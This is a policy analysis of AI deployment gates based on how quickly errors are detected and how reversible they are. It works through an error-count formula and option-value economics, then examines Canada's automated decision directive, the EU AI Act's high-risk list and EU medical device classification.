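# Regulatory Gates for AI Deployment by Domain and Reversibility

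## What it means to tie permission to detection time and reversibility

A deployment gate is a rule that withholds permission to use or release an AI system until stated conditions are met. Some laws sort AI systems into risk classes and attach duties to each class. Some regulators let firms test a product under supervision before a wider launch, and road authorities issue permits for automated vehicles in stages. Companies that build the most capable AI models have written their own release rules. These gates differ in how much they depend on the detection time and reversibility of a system's errors. Detection time is the time between an error and its discovery by someone able to act on it. Reversibility is how fully, how soon and at what cost people can undo an error's effects.

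Every gate must specify who decides, what evidence they need, what the permission covers, and how it widens or ends. Suppose a welfare agency wants software to decide benefit claims. The decision to allow this could belong to the head of the agency, an outside regulator, or the supplier. The evidence could include test results on old claims or an independent audit. The permission could cover only renewals, in one region, on up to 500 claims a day. If the permission has no expiry date and no trigger for withdrawal, everything depends on the first decision, because nothing the agency learns afterwards can change it.

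### Stopping, undoing and repairing

An official who calls a deployment reversible may only mean that the agency can switch the software off. Switching it off prevents further wrong refusals but does not undo the ones already sent. To undo those, the agency needs a record of which claims the software decided and on what data, some way to recognise the wrong decisions, the legal power to reopen them, and staff to do the work. Even then, correcting a decision may not repair the harm, because a claimant may have lost their flat months before receiving back pay.

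Stopping, undoing and repairing therefore need separate evidence. Stopping is usually the easiest to demonstrate, but a gate that requires only an off switch does not establish whether a system's effects can be reversed.

A decision can also be partly undone, and its harm partly repaired. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost–benefit analysis for environmental decisions, gives the example of a primary forest cleared for farming. A secondary forest may later grow in its place and look much the same, but with different ecology. Back pay is a similarly partial repair if the person doesn't get the flat back.

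The claimant may know on the first day that the refusal is wrong, but detection time runs until the caseworker with power to reopen the claim learns of the error. That may not happen until an appeal arrives months later.

### Counting the errors that last

A simple product joins the two properties:

**lasting errors = uses per day × error rate × days to detection × share that cannot be undone**

Suppose the agency's software decides 10,000 claims a day and gets 1% of them wrong, which is 100 errors a day, and 5% of those errors are permanent. If staff discover the fault after 2 days, the software has made 200 errors, 10 of them permanent. If they discover it after 200 days, it has made 20,000 errors, 1,000 of them permanent. The software is equally accurate in both cases, so an accuracy test before release could not distinguish between them.

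A gate can act on any of the four factors. An agency that cannot shorten a 200-day detection time could cap the software at 100 claims a day, which would bring the number of lasting errors back to 10. The simplest way to tie permission to detection time is to permit a smaller scale when errors take longer to discover.

The formula understates the system's lasting errors in at least two ways. It assumes that the agency stops the software on the day it finds the fault. If staff find a fault in 2 days but a committee takes another 10 to act, the count of lasting errors rises from 10 to 60. It also treats the permanent share as fixed, though that share will often grow with delay. Staff can cancel a wrong refusal within the week, before the rent is due. If the permanent share had climbed to 20% by day 200, the agency would face 4,000 lasting errors. The formula also ignores severity, so a lost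 flat and a lost afternoon each count as one error.

Figures for the permanent share are hard to find, but Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a rough one for AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools. Anthropic had its Claude model classify 998,481 individual agent actions, and 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. A typical example was sending an email to a customer. This figure is a share of all actions, whereas the formula needs a share of errors, and errors may be concentrated in the harder cases. Nearly half of the actions came from software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version. And because Claude judged each action alone, the count would not include a chain of reversible steps with a permanent result.

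The idea of pairing detection time with reversibility is older than the current debate about AI. In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, wrote about technologies that are insensitive to error. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, explains that with such technologies, people can discover and remedy a mistaken decision quickly, and the mistake makes little difference to the final outcome. Collingridge called the cost of applying the remedy the control cost. His work is better known for describing a dilemma. While a technology is young enough to control, society knows too little about its harms to justify controlling it, and by the time the harms are apparent, control has become slow and expensive.

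### Why irreversibility gives waiting a value

So far, this section has assumed that the error rate is known. Usually a decision-maker does not know whether a system will do more good than harm, and may then have a reason to wait other than timidity. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave the classic form of this argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Their decision-maker can develop or preserve a natural area in each of two periods, cannot reverse development, and learns about its consequences between the periods.

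An AI system can take the place of the development. Deploying it now earns 10 in the first period. In the second period, the system is worth either +100, with probability 0.6, or −120, with probability 0.4. The decision-maker learns which just before that period begins.

- **Deploy now, with withdrawal possible:** 10 + 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 70.
- **Wait, then deploy only on good news:** 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60.
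- **Deploy now, with withdrawal impossible:** 10 + 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 = 22.

If the decision-maker can withdraw the system, waiting merely forfeits the first 10. If not, waiting wins by 38.

An analyst who works only with averages can easily miss this. The second period is worth +12 on average (60 − 48), so the analyst compares 22 for deploying now with 12 for deploying later, and deploys now. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe replacing uncertain amounts with their averages as a common tendency in cost–benefit analysis. Holding back is actually worth 60, because the decision-maker will know more by the second period. The difference of 48 between this value and the average is what Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value, and it equals the expected loss that the information lets the decision-maker avoid (0.4 × 120). The OECD chapter uses the term for the gain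 over the best commitment available today, which here is 38 (60 − 22), but both definitions lead to the same choice.

None of this is a general case for delay. As Fisher and Hanemann point out in defending Arrow and Fisher, the original argument allowed that an irreversible act may still be the right one. In the example, first-period earnings above 48 would justify deploying at once, whether or not the system could be withdrawn later. Waiting can also do permanent damage. The OECD chapter makes this point about climate policy, where warming continues while governments gather evidence, and a hospital that delays a good diagnostic system has a similar problem.

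The argument also depends on learning. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, notes that the option to postpone has value only because the decision-maker expects to learn, and that what they learn is valuable only because they can still postpone. In the example, a moratorium during which nobody studies anything is worth 12, less than the 22 for reckless deployment.

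In these models, "reversible" means something closer to "can be stopped" than "can be undone." Withdrawing the system removes the second-period loss, but whatever happened in the first period stays in the sum, so lasting errors belong in the first-period figure. Suppose the figure of 10 leaves them out, and each one reduces the value of deploying now by 0.03. If detection takes 2 days, the 10 lasting errors reduce that value by 0.3, to 69.7. If detection takes 200 days, the 1,000 lasting errors reduce it by 30, to 40. Even though the off switch works perfectly, waiting is then the better choice, because it is worth 60.

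The calculation also depends on whose losses it includes. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a firm choosing whether to deploy AI, run a pilot or wait. In that paper, deployment is irreversible because the firm cannot recover its implementation costs. A supplier on a monthly contract may have no such costs, and so no private reason to wait, even though the people subject to its errors have good reason to want it to.

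### When the evidence comes only from use

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning and contrast it with dependent learning, where development itself produces the information. An oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil offshore, but a botanist can study a forest plant's medicinal value without clearing the forest. Fisher and Hanemann thought independent learning was often more relevant to environmental decisions.

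AI systems raise both kinds of questions. The agency can measure accuracy on old claims before it decides any new ones. But it can learn little from old claims about whether caseworkers will stop reading the files, or how claimants will change their applications once they know that software reads them.

Suppose the agency in the example first runs a trial at 5% of full scale, and assume for now that the trial reveals everything. In the bad case, if the agency cannot withdraw the system, it is left with the losses on that 5%.

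| The system and the evidence | Deploy fully now | Trial at 5% | Hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can be withdrawn; evidence comes with time | 70 | 60.5 | 60 |
| Cannot be withdrawn; evidence comes with time | 22 | 58.1 | 60 |
| Can be withdrawn; evidence comes only from use | 70 | 60.5 | 12 |
| Cannot be withdrawn; evidence comes only from use | 22 | 58.1 | 12 |

The value of holding back falls to 12 when evidence comes only from use, since the agency would enter the second period knowing no more than it did in the first. The trial is clearly best in the last row. It is also within 9.5 of the best choice in every other row, which should interest a regulator who is unsure whether a system can be withdrawn.

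Economists disagree about how fast society should adopt AI largely because they make different assumptions about how harms are discovered. Acemoglu and Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about risks over time and conclude that adoption should be gradual. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that harms are discovered only through use and finds that this generally favours faster adoption, especially if adoption is reversible. If adoption is irreversible, Gans finds that partial adoption in the first period can be best. Neither assumption fits AI in general, so a gate designer has to ask which one fits each harm.

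The assumption that a 5% trial reveals everything is doubtful. *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty* (Attanasi and Montesano, 2010) lets the chance of learning rise with the size of the trial, and Gans sets the chance of a warning about a harmful system equal to the share of full adoption. Under Gans's assumption, the value of the 5% trial in the last row of the table falls from 58.1 to 14.8. The best choice is then a much larger trial, at about 60% of full scale, worth 29.5. Small trials are attractive when a few uses teach a great deal, but a few uses teach little about rare faults. A fault that affects one use in 10,000 needs about 30,000 uses to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

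The length of a trial matters as much as its size. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, allow for the possibility that short-run harm is a noisy guide to long-run harm. A 30-day trial of a system whose errors take 200 days to surface will probably look like a success.

Guerreiro and colleagues derive a two-stage gate from this kind of reasoning. The regulator either permits release or first requires a test on a limited number of users, then uses the results to permit wider release or order withdrawal. They favor this gate over a tax on expected harm because developers may be more optimistic than society about the risks. The regulator cannot observe what developers believe, so it cannot set the right tax, but it can run the gate without that knowledge. As an example of a limited release, they cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of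 its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. European law has long required genetically modified organisms to be released step by step.

### A precedent in engineering

Manufacturers already score how easily they can catch a failure. In failure mode and effects analysis, a method common in the car industry, a team lists the ways a part or process could fail and rates each from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection. The failures the team is least likely to catch get a detection rating of 10. According to *RPNs*, by the software company PTC, the team usually multiplies the three ratings into a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000 and addresses the failures with the highest numbers first.

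The formula is only a partial precedent. Rockwell Automation, an industrial supplier, defines detection as the likelihood of identifying a failure before it reaches the customer. A part can score well on this pre-release measure and still fail unnoticed for years on the road. The formula also has no rating for reversibility.

Its history is a reason for caution about using the lasting-error count as a pass mark. A severe, rare failure (10 × 2 × 5) and a trivial, frequent one (2 × 10 × 5) both score 100. The Automotive Industry Action Group's manual, AIAG (2008), advises against using the number as the primary measure of risk. According to Quality Digest, the handbook that the group published with its German counterpart in 2019 adds a supplementary analysis of monitoring and system response, which is closer to detection after release.

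### Three questions for judging a rule

AI rules often use words such as "risk", "impact" and "safeguards", which a reader can easily take to imply detection time and reversibility. Three questions make the test stricter.

1. **Does the text of the rule mention detection time or reversibility?** A general duty to manage risk is not enough, because a decision-maker could comply with it and never consider how long errors stay hidden.

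2. **Does the answer change the permission?** Canada's federal government, for instance, grades automated decision systems partly by how reversible their effects are, and what matters is whether a worse grade brings a smaller permitted scale, a longer trial, stricter conditions or a refusal. If every answer leads to the same permission, the question is paperwork.

3. **Does anyone check the answer after release?** An applicant's estimate that staff will find errors within 2 days is a forecast. Someone has to compare it with the dates on which staff actually found them, try to reverse a sample of wrong decisions, and have the power to narrow the permission if the forecast was wrong.

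## Canada's impact levels for automated government decisions

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019, sets conditions that federal departments must meet before they use software to make or support decisions about people and businesses. The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that oversees government administration, issues the directive. The board's staff, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, maintain a questionnaire that departments must complete. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four impact levels. The level determines who must review and approve the system and whether a human must make the final decision.

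Reversibility is part of the directive's description of each level, but it accounts for only a few points in the score.

### Which systems need permission

The directive applies to a system that meets five conditions, which the Secretariat explains in its *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The system must be used by one of about 97 federal institutions. The institution must have developed or bought it after 1 April 2020, or significantly modified it since. The system must contribute to an administrative decision, meaning one that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. It must replace or assist human judgment. It must also be in production, meaning it affects real clients.

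The directive covers more than AI. Simple rules count if they stand in for an official's judgment, but a check that an applicant is at least 18 doesn't where a regulation plainly sets that age. A system still needs an assessment when an official makes the decision, even if it only scores applications or summarises the file for that official.

A pilot also counts as production if its results affect real clients. The welfare agency in the earlier example would have to complete the whole process before a trial on 5% of claims, just as it would before a full launch. This protects the people in the trial but gives the agency no formal incentive to start small.

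The directive does not apply to the Canada Revenue Agency, a large user of automation, because of the agency's founding law. It also does not apply to national security systems, although the Secretariat encourages departments to follow as much of it for those systems as they safely can.

### From questionnaire to duties

A department completes the questionnaire, called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production. The second assessment confirms that the answers match what the department built, and the department publishes the result. The table combines the current score ranges from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* with the main duties in the 2023 text of its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

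| Impact level | Share of maximum score | Typical effects | Expert reviewers | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | None | System may decide | None |
| II | 26–50% | Likely reversible and short-term | At least one | System may decide | None |
| III | 51–75% | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | At least one | Human | Deputy head |
| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible and perpetual | At least two | Human | Treasury Board |

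A deputy head runs a department, so permission at Level III comes from inside the organisation that wants the system. Only Level IV requires permission from outside. The requirement for a human to make the final decision also starts at Level III, but how much protection it gives depends on whether that person really checks the system's output.

A higher level changes some terms of the permission, but no level caps the number of decisions per day, requires a trial period or sets an expiry date. An agency can take a Level III system from no automated decisions to 10,000 a day as soon as its deputy head approves it.

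The government has since amended the directive. The Secretariat's consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the existing approvals at Levels III and IV and the requirement that a human make the final decision at both levels. It added approval by an assistant deputy minister, a senior official below the deputy head, at Levels I and II. It also expanded each level's description to cover the system's context and data as well as the decision's effects. The draft changed the description of Level I effects to "easily reversible" and still described Level IV effects as irreversible and perpetual.

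Other changes in the draft dealt more with finding and correcting errors. Departments would have to record complaints, unexpected effects and cases where staff overrode the system, and then use those records to fix problems. They would also have to give people a timely, effective and easy-to-use way to challenge decisions. These duties applied at every impact level, and they could help departments find errors sooner and make decisions easier to reverse. But the draft set no deadline for finding or correcting errors.

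According to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposal for adapting an American risk framework to Canadian rules, existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply with the directive. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's May 2026 guidance on the questionnaire confirms that higher impact levels still require stricter peer review and more human involvement. The guidance cites different section numbers from the 2024 draft, so the draft's wording may not match the current rule.

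### What sets the level

The current questionnaire has 65 risk questions, worth up to 169 points.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |

The impact area has one question on reversibility and one on duration. The Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) lists four answers for a decision's effects: reversible, likely reversible, difficult to reverse and irreversible. The answers on duration range from brief, through months and years, to perpetual. None of the risk questions covers how long an error could go unnoticed.

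In an older version of the tool, "reversible" and "brief" scored 1 point each. If the four answers to each question run from 1 to 4 points, the two questions together are worth at most 8 points, or 4.7% of the total. Changing both answers from best to worst would add 6 points, or 3.6%. Each level covers about 42 points, so this would raise the level only of a system already close to a boundary.

The scoring can produce odd results. A system with the worst possible answer to all 20 impact questions would score 52 points for them, or 31% of the maximum, which falls within Level II. To reach Level III, it would need about 34 more points from other questions, such as those about its data or supplier. A real system would score some of those points, but not necessarily enough. Conversely, a system with brief, reversible effects could reach Level IV.

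Departments can also reduce their risk score through the questionnaire's 41 mitigation questions, which cover matters such as consultation, data quality, audit trails and privacy and are worth up to 77 points. A department that earns at least 62 points, or just over 80%, deducts 15% from its risk score, while one that earns fewer deducts nothing. For example, a system with a risk score of 95, which is 56% of the maximum, would be at Level III. The deduction would lower its score to 80.75, or 48%, which is Level II. The system could then make final decisions without a human, and the deputy head would not need to approve it. For any system with a risk score above 40, the deduction is larger than the 6-point difference between the best and worst answers on reversibility and duration.

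Officials who don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. For reversibility, that option is "reversible". A department that has never examined whether it could undo its errors therefore gets the same score as one that has tested this and found that it can. The instruction applies both to the first assessment, during design, and to the second, just before the system is used on real people. It is easier to defend during design, when many facts are still unknown and the department will have to complete the form again. Arrow and Fisher's argument supports the opposite approach, since uncertainty about a permanent loss can be a reason to hold back.

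### The case for a broad score

The Secretariat has good reasons to ask about more than reversibility. The directive is meant to make government decisions transparent, accountable and procedurally fair, and according to its 2023 text, the fairness the law requires depends on how significant a decision is and how it affects a person's rights. A benefit refusal that an appeal can overturn within a week may still be discriminatory. If the algorithm is secret, the claimant may be unable to find out why their claim was refused. A score based only on reversibility could put such a system at Level I, where the 2023 text requires neither notice to clients nor peer review.

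Some of the data questions may also measure reversibility indirectly. A system gets risk points if it connects to other IT systems, and a wrong result that has spread to several databases is harder to undo than one in a single file.

An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* guidance stated that reversibility and expected duration distinguish the impact levels. The May 2026 version lists them alongside the system's context and the risks of its data, which describes the scoring more accurately.

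These reasons justify asking many questions but not simply adding up the answers, because low-risk data can then offset permanent harm in the total score. The Secretariat could keep all 65 questions and still set a minimum level for any system whose effects are irreversible.

### A published assessment

Canada's employment insurance programme shows how officials answer these questions in practice. When new information arrives about a claim, staff may have to recalculate the benefit. About 300,000 recalculations a year have joined the queue since 2013, and during the pandemic the number rose above 1.7 million. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a machine-learning model for reducing the backlog. For terminated or dormant claims, the model predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The programme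 can then close the "no change" cases and have officers review the others first.

The department scored the system at 30 using an older version of the questionnaire, which put the system at Level I. Questions about data accounted for 18 of the 30 points. The system scored 4 points for using personal information, 4 for drawing on several data sources and 4 for connecting to other IT systems. The answers "reversible" and "brief" added 1 point each.

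To justify their answers on the form about reversibility and duration, officials wrote that the model would reduce the backlog and let officers concentrate on cases with a significant impact. They pasted the same paragraph under several other questions. The paragraph gives a reason to build the system but does not explain how the department would find claimants it had underpaid and send them the money.

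"Reversible" may still be the right answer. According to the department, the worst case is that the model marks a claim as "no change" when the claimant was entitled to more, and back pay can repair much of that harm. The assessment also contains some evidence that the department could correct such errors. An audit trail records every recommendation and the system version that made it, so staff could list the claims handled by a faulty version. Officials can override the system, and claimants can challenge a decision. But this evidence appears among the mitigation questions, and nobody used it to support the answer on reversibility.

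The safeguards for detecting errors are weaker. Staff check a random sample of the "no change" claims, and an officer recalculates a claim if the claimant asks about it. The assessment does not state the size of the sample or how often staff draw it. Level I did not require the department to tell claimants that it was using the system, and people with dormant claims may have little reason to ask. An underpayment outside the sample could go undetected indefinitely, which would make it permanent in practice.

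The department also reports that the model identifies "no change" claims accurately 90% of the time. This could mean 90% of the claims the model marks "no change" are unchanged. In that case, 10,000 of every 100,000 closed claims would be wrong, though some of those errors would favour the claimant. Or it could mean the model finds 90% of all unchanged claims, which would leave the number of wrongly closed claims unknown. Nobody can estimate how many errors last without knowing that number and how long errors take to detect.

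Different answers on reversibility would have left the system at Level I. If "irreversible" and "perpetual" were worth 4 points each, choosing them would have raised the score from 30 to 36, or 21% of the current maximum. Even with all 52 points now available for impact, plus the 21 it scored elsewhere, the system would have reached only 43%, or Level II. This comparison is rough because the current questionnaire has new questions, including one about what happens to people whom a system wrongly includes or overlooks, a situation close to the worst case here.

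The assessment also contains a contradiction that a reviewer might have caught. Officials reported that the system connects to other IT systems, but elsewhere on the form they earned a mitigation point for using the information in a closed system, with no connection to any other system. Level I requires no peer review, so a department's own answers can exempt it from the review that would check them. The 2024 draft asked reviewers to examine the assessment itself, but only at Level II and above.

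### The compliance record

Departments were slow to publish assessments. In the directive's early days, Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited a newspaper report of only one submission, from the Treasury Board itself. By August 2024, departments had published 22, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024), which also judged that their quality had improved.

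It is harder to find out whether any system has reached Level IV. The search listing on the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* shows each assessment's title, publisher and dates but not its level, so a reader has to open the assessments one by one.

In November 2025 the government published its first register of AI systems across federal bodies. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 organisations, and classed 86% of the systems as internal tools for efficiency. The organisations were still developing 44% of the systems and had put 39% into production.

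The counts of 22 assessments and 409 registered systems can't be used to calculate how often departments complied with the directive, because neither gives the number of systems that fall under it. Many of the registered systems, such as tools that transcribe meetings or search documents, may play no part in administrative decisions, and the two counts are more than a year apart. The register may also be incomplete. The OECD's entry on it describes an early version that officials assembled from existing sources, including the published assessments, so systems missing from those sources could be missing from the register too.

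Das and colleagues were more concerned with what departments had left out. Some entries described a system as a pilot or an experiment, so readers at least know that it may fail. Others stressed accuracy and reliability, or did not mention errors at all, even for tasks such as checking identity documents, where mistakes are likely. Few entries explained how staff learn to recognise a system's failures. Das and colleagues studied the entries rather than the systems themselves, so a department may train its staff well and not mention it.

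The fields listed for each entry in the register include the system's purpose, users, data sources, developer and results, but not its impact level. Someone who finds the employment insurance model there would need to read the separate assessment to learn that officials had rated its effects reversible.

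## Reversibility in the EU high-risk list and in medical device classes

Canada's questionnaire scores each government system separately, whereas the EU's main AI law, the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), lists in advance the uses that need safeguards. The supplier of a system with a listed use has the same core duties regardless of how easily people can undo the system's errors. In the Act's classification rules, reversibility matters only when the European Commission changes the list. EU medical device law, which applies alongside the Act, uses irreversible harm to set each product's class.

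### How the Act sorts AI systems

| Group | What puts a system in it | Who checks it before release | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | A banned use or capability | Nobody, because release is illegal | 2 February 2025; two newer bans from 2 December 2026 |
| Regulated products (Annex I) | The AI is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs outside assessment under EU product law | Usually an outside body | 2 August 2028 |
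| Listed uses (Annex III) | The provider intends the system for a use on the list | Usually the provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Exempt listed uses (Article 6(3)) | The system plays only a minor part in a decision | The provider | 2 December 2027 |

Systems in the two middle rows are high-risk. Most other AI systems need no permission under the Act, though some have transparency duties.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, added the two newer bans. They cover AI that produces child sexual abuse material and AI that produces realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. The preamble cites lasting psychological harm as a reason for banning the intimate images. A general image generator can stay on the market if its provider takes reasonable measures to prevent such images and to correct any misuse discovered.

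Police need something close to a permit to use live facial recognition in public places. The Act allows it only for certain purposes, and a court or independent authority must approve each use, with limits on time, place and the people sought. In an emergency, police can start first and apply within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. This only partly reverses the use, because deleting a false match does not undo an arrest that followed from it.

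Annex I covers products such as medical devices, lifts and toys. The 2026 amendment narrowed this group. A feature that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The European Parliament and Council also exempted machinery from the Act's direct high-risk duties and told the Commission to add matching requirements to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

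Annex III has eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. It lists only specific uses within each area. The welfare agency's software is on the list because it decides who receives public benefits. According to the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), whether a system falls under a listed use depends only on its intended purpose. The software stays on the list even if an official makes the final decision, or if it decides 100 claims a day instead of 10,000, although supervised tests before release have their own rules.

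### The exemption for minor roles

A provider can exempt a system with a listed use if the system does one of four limited jobs:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a human has finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the finished human assessment unless a human properly reviews it.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

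A system that profiles people can never qualify. Profiling here means automated use of personal data to evaluate traits such as someone's finances, health or behaviour.

The European Commission states in the draft that these conditions rule out a separate assessment of risk. A provider therefore can't get an exemption by showing that staff would catch and reverse every error within a day. But a system that meets a condition can be exempt even if some risk remains.

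Nevertheless, the draft exempts some systems whose errors are easy to find. Visa software is exempt if it scans files, sorts documents into fixed folders and marks exact duplicates, as long as it doesn't hide documents or label them more or less useful. An official can still see a misfiled document. The draft also exempts a tool that looks for unusual patterns in completed eligibility checks, which could help detect errors sooner. The Commission's reason for both exemptions is that the software has little influence on the decision.

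Canada placed its employment insurance model at the lowest impact level, but the model would probably be high-risk in the EU because the programme closes claims based on the model's predictions.

A provider does not need approval for an exemption, but it must document its reasoning, register the system and hand over the documentation if an authority asks. The 2026 amendment removed the provider's summary of its grounds, among other things, from the registration form, so outsiders have less information for identifying wrongly exempt systems.

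### What a provider must do before release

The provider of a high-risk AI system must manage the system's risks, meet quality criteria for training data, write technical documentation, and build in logging and human oversight. The provider must also show that the system is accurate, robust and secure. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before release against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. The provider must then judge the remaining risk acceptable.

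Article 9 does not mention detection time or reversibility. A careful provider of benefits software could set a limit on how many days errors may go unnoticed, but the article would also allow a risk analysis that leaves this out.

For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, providers check their own compliance. Systems in the eighth area, biometrics, may need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that national authorities have approved to assess products. Providers of biometric systems can still check their own compliance if they fully apply harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the EU accepts as evidence of compliance. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines for these standards in April and August 2025 and had published one standard, on quality management.

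For products in Annex I, the provider follows the procedure in the relevant product law. A notified body's certificate lasts at most five years for a product and four for a listed use. A provider that assesses its own system has no certificate to renew, but it must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. The welfare agency's supplier could therefore approve its own software once and, without such a modification, never reassess it, whatever the agency later learned about how long errors stay hidden. The supplier would still have to monitor the system after release.

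The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products, mainly because standards and national authorities were not ready.

Systems already on the market get even more time. If a provider launches a recruitment tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model indefinitely, and the duties begin only if it significantly changes the design. This gives the provider a reason to avoid a major redesign, even one that would make errors easier to find. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same.

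### A reversibility criterion with little to decide

The Commission can add a use to Annex III if the use falls within one of the eight areas and poses at least as great a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights as uses already listed. Article 7(2) lists eleven criteria for judging that risk. Criterion (i) is the extent to which the system's outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible", taking into account the technical means available. Under the same clause, an outcome with an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights does not count as easily reversible.

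This addition leaves the criterion with little effect. Suppose the Commission considers adding to the high-risk list software that energy companies use to decide which households to disconnect for unpaid bills. A company can restore the supply within an hour. If disconnection harms people's health or rights, the outcome legally counts as not easily reversible, however fast the company reconnects them. If disconnection does no such harm, the Commission has no ground for adding the software, so the speed of reconnection doesn't matter then either.

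The legislators had good reason to make the addition, because a company can reverse a disconnection without repairing the harm to someone whose medical equipment stopped. Without it, suppliers could argue that a right of appeal makes their systems harmless. The criteria also apply when the Commission considers removing a use from the list, so the addition stops suppliers from getting a use removed by arguing that its errors are easy to correct.

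The drawback is that the clause groups very different harms together. A benefit payment that arrives a week late and the deportation of someone entitled to asylum can both affect fundamental rights, and neither counts as easily reversible. The Commission could still give more weight to harm that is impossible to undo than to harm that is merely difficult to undo, since the clause only rules out treating either as "easily" reversible, but the clause doesn't require it to do so.

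A system may also look safer under criterion (i) if its operators catch errors quickly. If staff cancel a wrong disconnection order before anyone cuts the supply, the error arguably never becomes an outcome with an adverse impact. The text does not settle this point, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

Other criteria address parts of reversibility under different names. Criterion (d) covers whether a human can override a harmful decision. Criterion (k) covers whether EU law already provides effective redress other than claims for damages, so the Commission can still take appeals into account. The Act does not assign weights to the criteria.

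Even a stronger version of criterion (i) would only help an authority decide which uses belong on the list, not whether one company's system is fit for release or on what scale. In the draft guidelines, the European Commission mentions its power to amend the list and the conditions for doing so, but does not discuss the criteria there. The draft also rules out a separate risk assessment for exemptions, so a provider applying it cannot use evidence of reversibility to change its system's classification.

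The criterion may also go unused for some time, because Article 7 is in the part of the Act that the amendment postponed to December 2027 for listed uses. After the Commission adopts a change, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have three months to object and can extend that period by another three.

### Irreversible harm as a product class

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 sorts devices into four classes, from I (lowest risk) through IIa and IIb to III. Under Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions on diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa by default. It moves to Class IIb if those decisions may cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to Class III if they may cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health. When the possible harm is a serious but non-fatal deterioration,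 its reversibility determines whether the software is in Class IIb or III.

The Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of national regulators, gives examples in its 2019 guidance. One product ranks chemotherapy options for patients with a particular genetic mutation. Another analyses images to guide treatment of acute stroke, where a wrong or late decision can leave the patient with permanent brain damage.

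| | Chemotherapy ranking | Stroke image analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Class | IIa | III |
| Notified body's review of technical files | A sample from each category of device | Every device |
| Clinical evidence | Can rest on existing data | New clinical investigation, with some exceptions |
| Safety update report | At least every two years | At least every year |
| Public summary of safety and performance | Not required | Required |

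The risk of irreversible harm therefore changes what the manufacturer must prove and how often it must report. Rule 11 has a stronger effect than criterion (i) because it applies to the individual product and brings stricter conditions when the possible harm is worse. A manufacturer can still work out the class in advance from the product's intended use.

Under Rule 11, monitoring software moves from Class IIa to IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could put a patient in immediate danger. This is the closest Rule 11 comes to measuring detection time, because staff watching such a patient have little time to notice that the software has missed something. But the classification depends on how fast the patient could come to harm, and a manufacturer does not have to show how fast staff would discover the error.

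In the chemotherapy example, a wrong choice of treatment can be fatal, so the words "may cause death" could easily cover it. But the guidance considers the role of the software's information as well as the patient's condition, and here a doctor chooses from the ranked list. The lower risk class therefore depends on the doctor catching a bad ranking. That safeguard is weak if automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, leads doctors to take the top option.

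The AI Act does not distinguish between these classes. A table in MDCG (2025), later guidance from the same committee, shows that AI devices in Classes IIa, IIb and III all meet the conditions for high-risk status because they need a notified body. Most Class I devices do not need one. The Act therefore puts the chemotherapy and stroke products in the same group.

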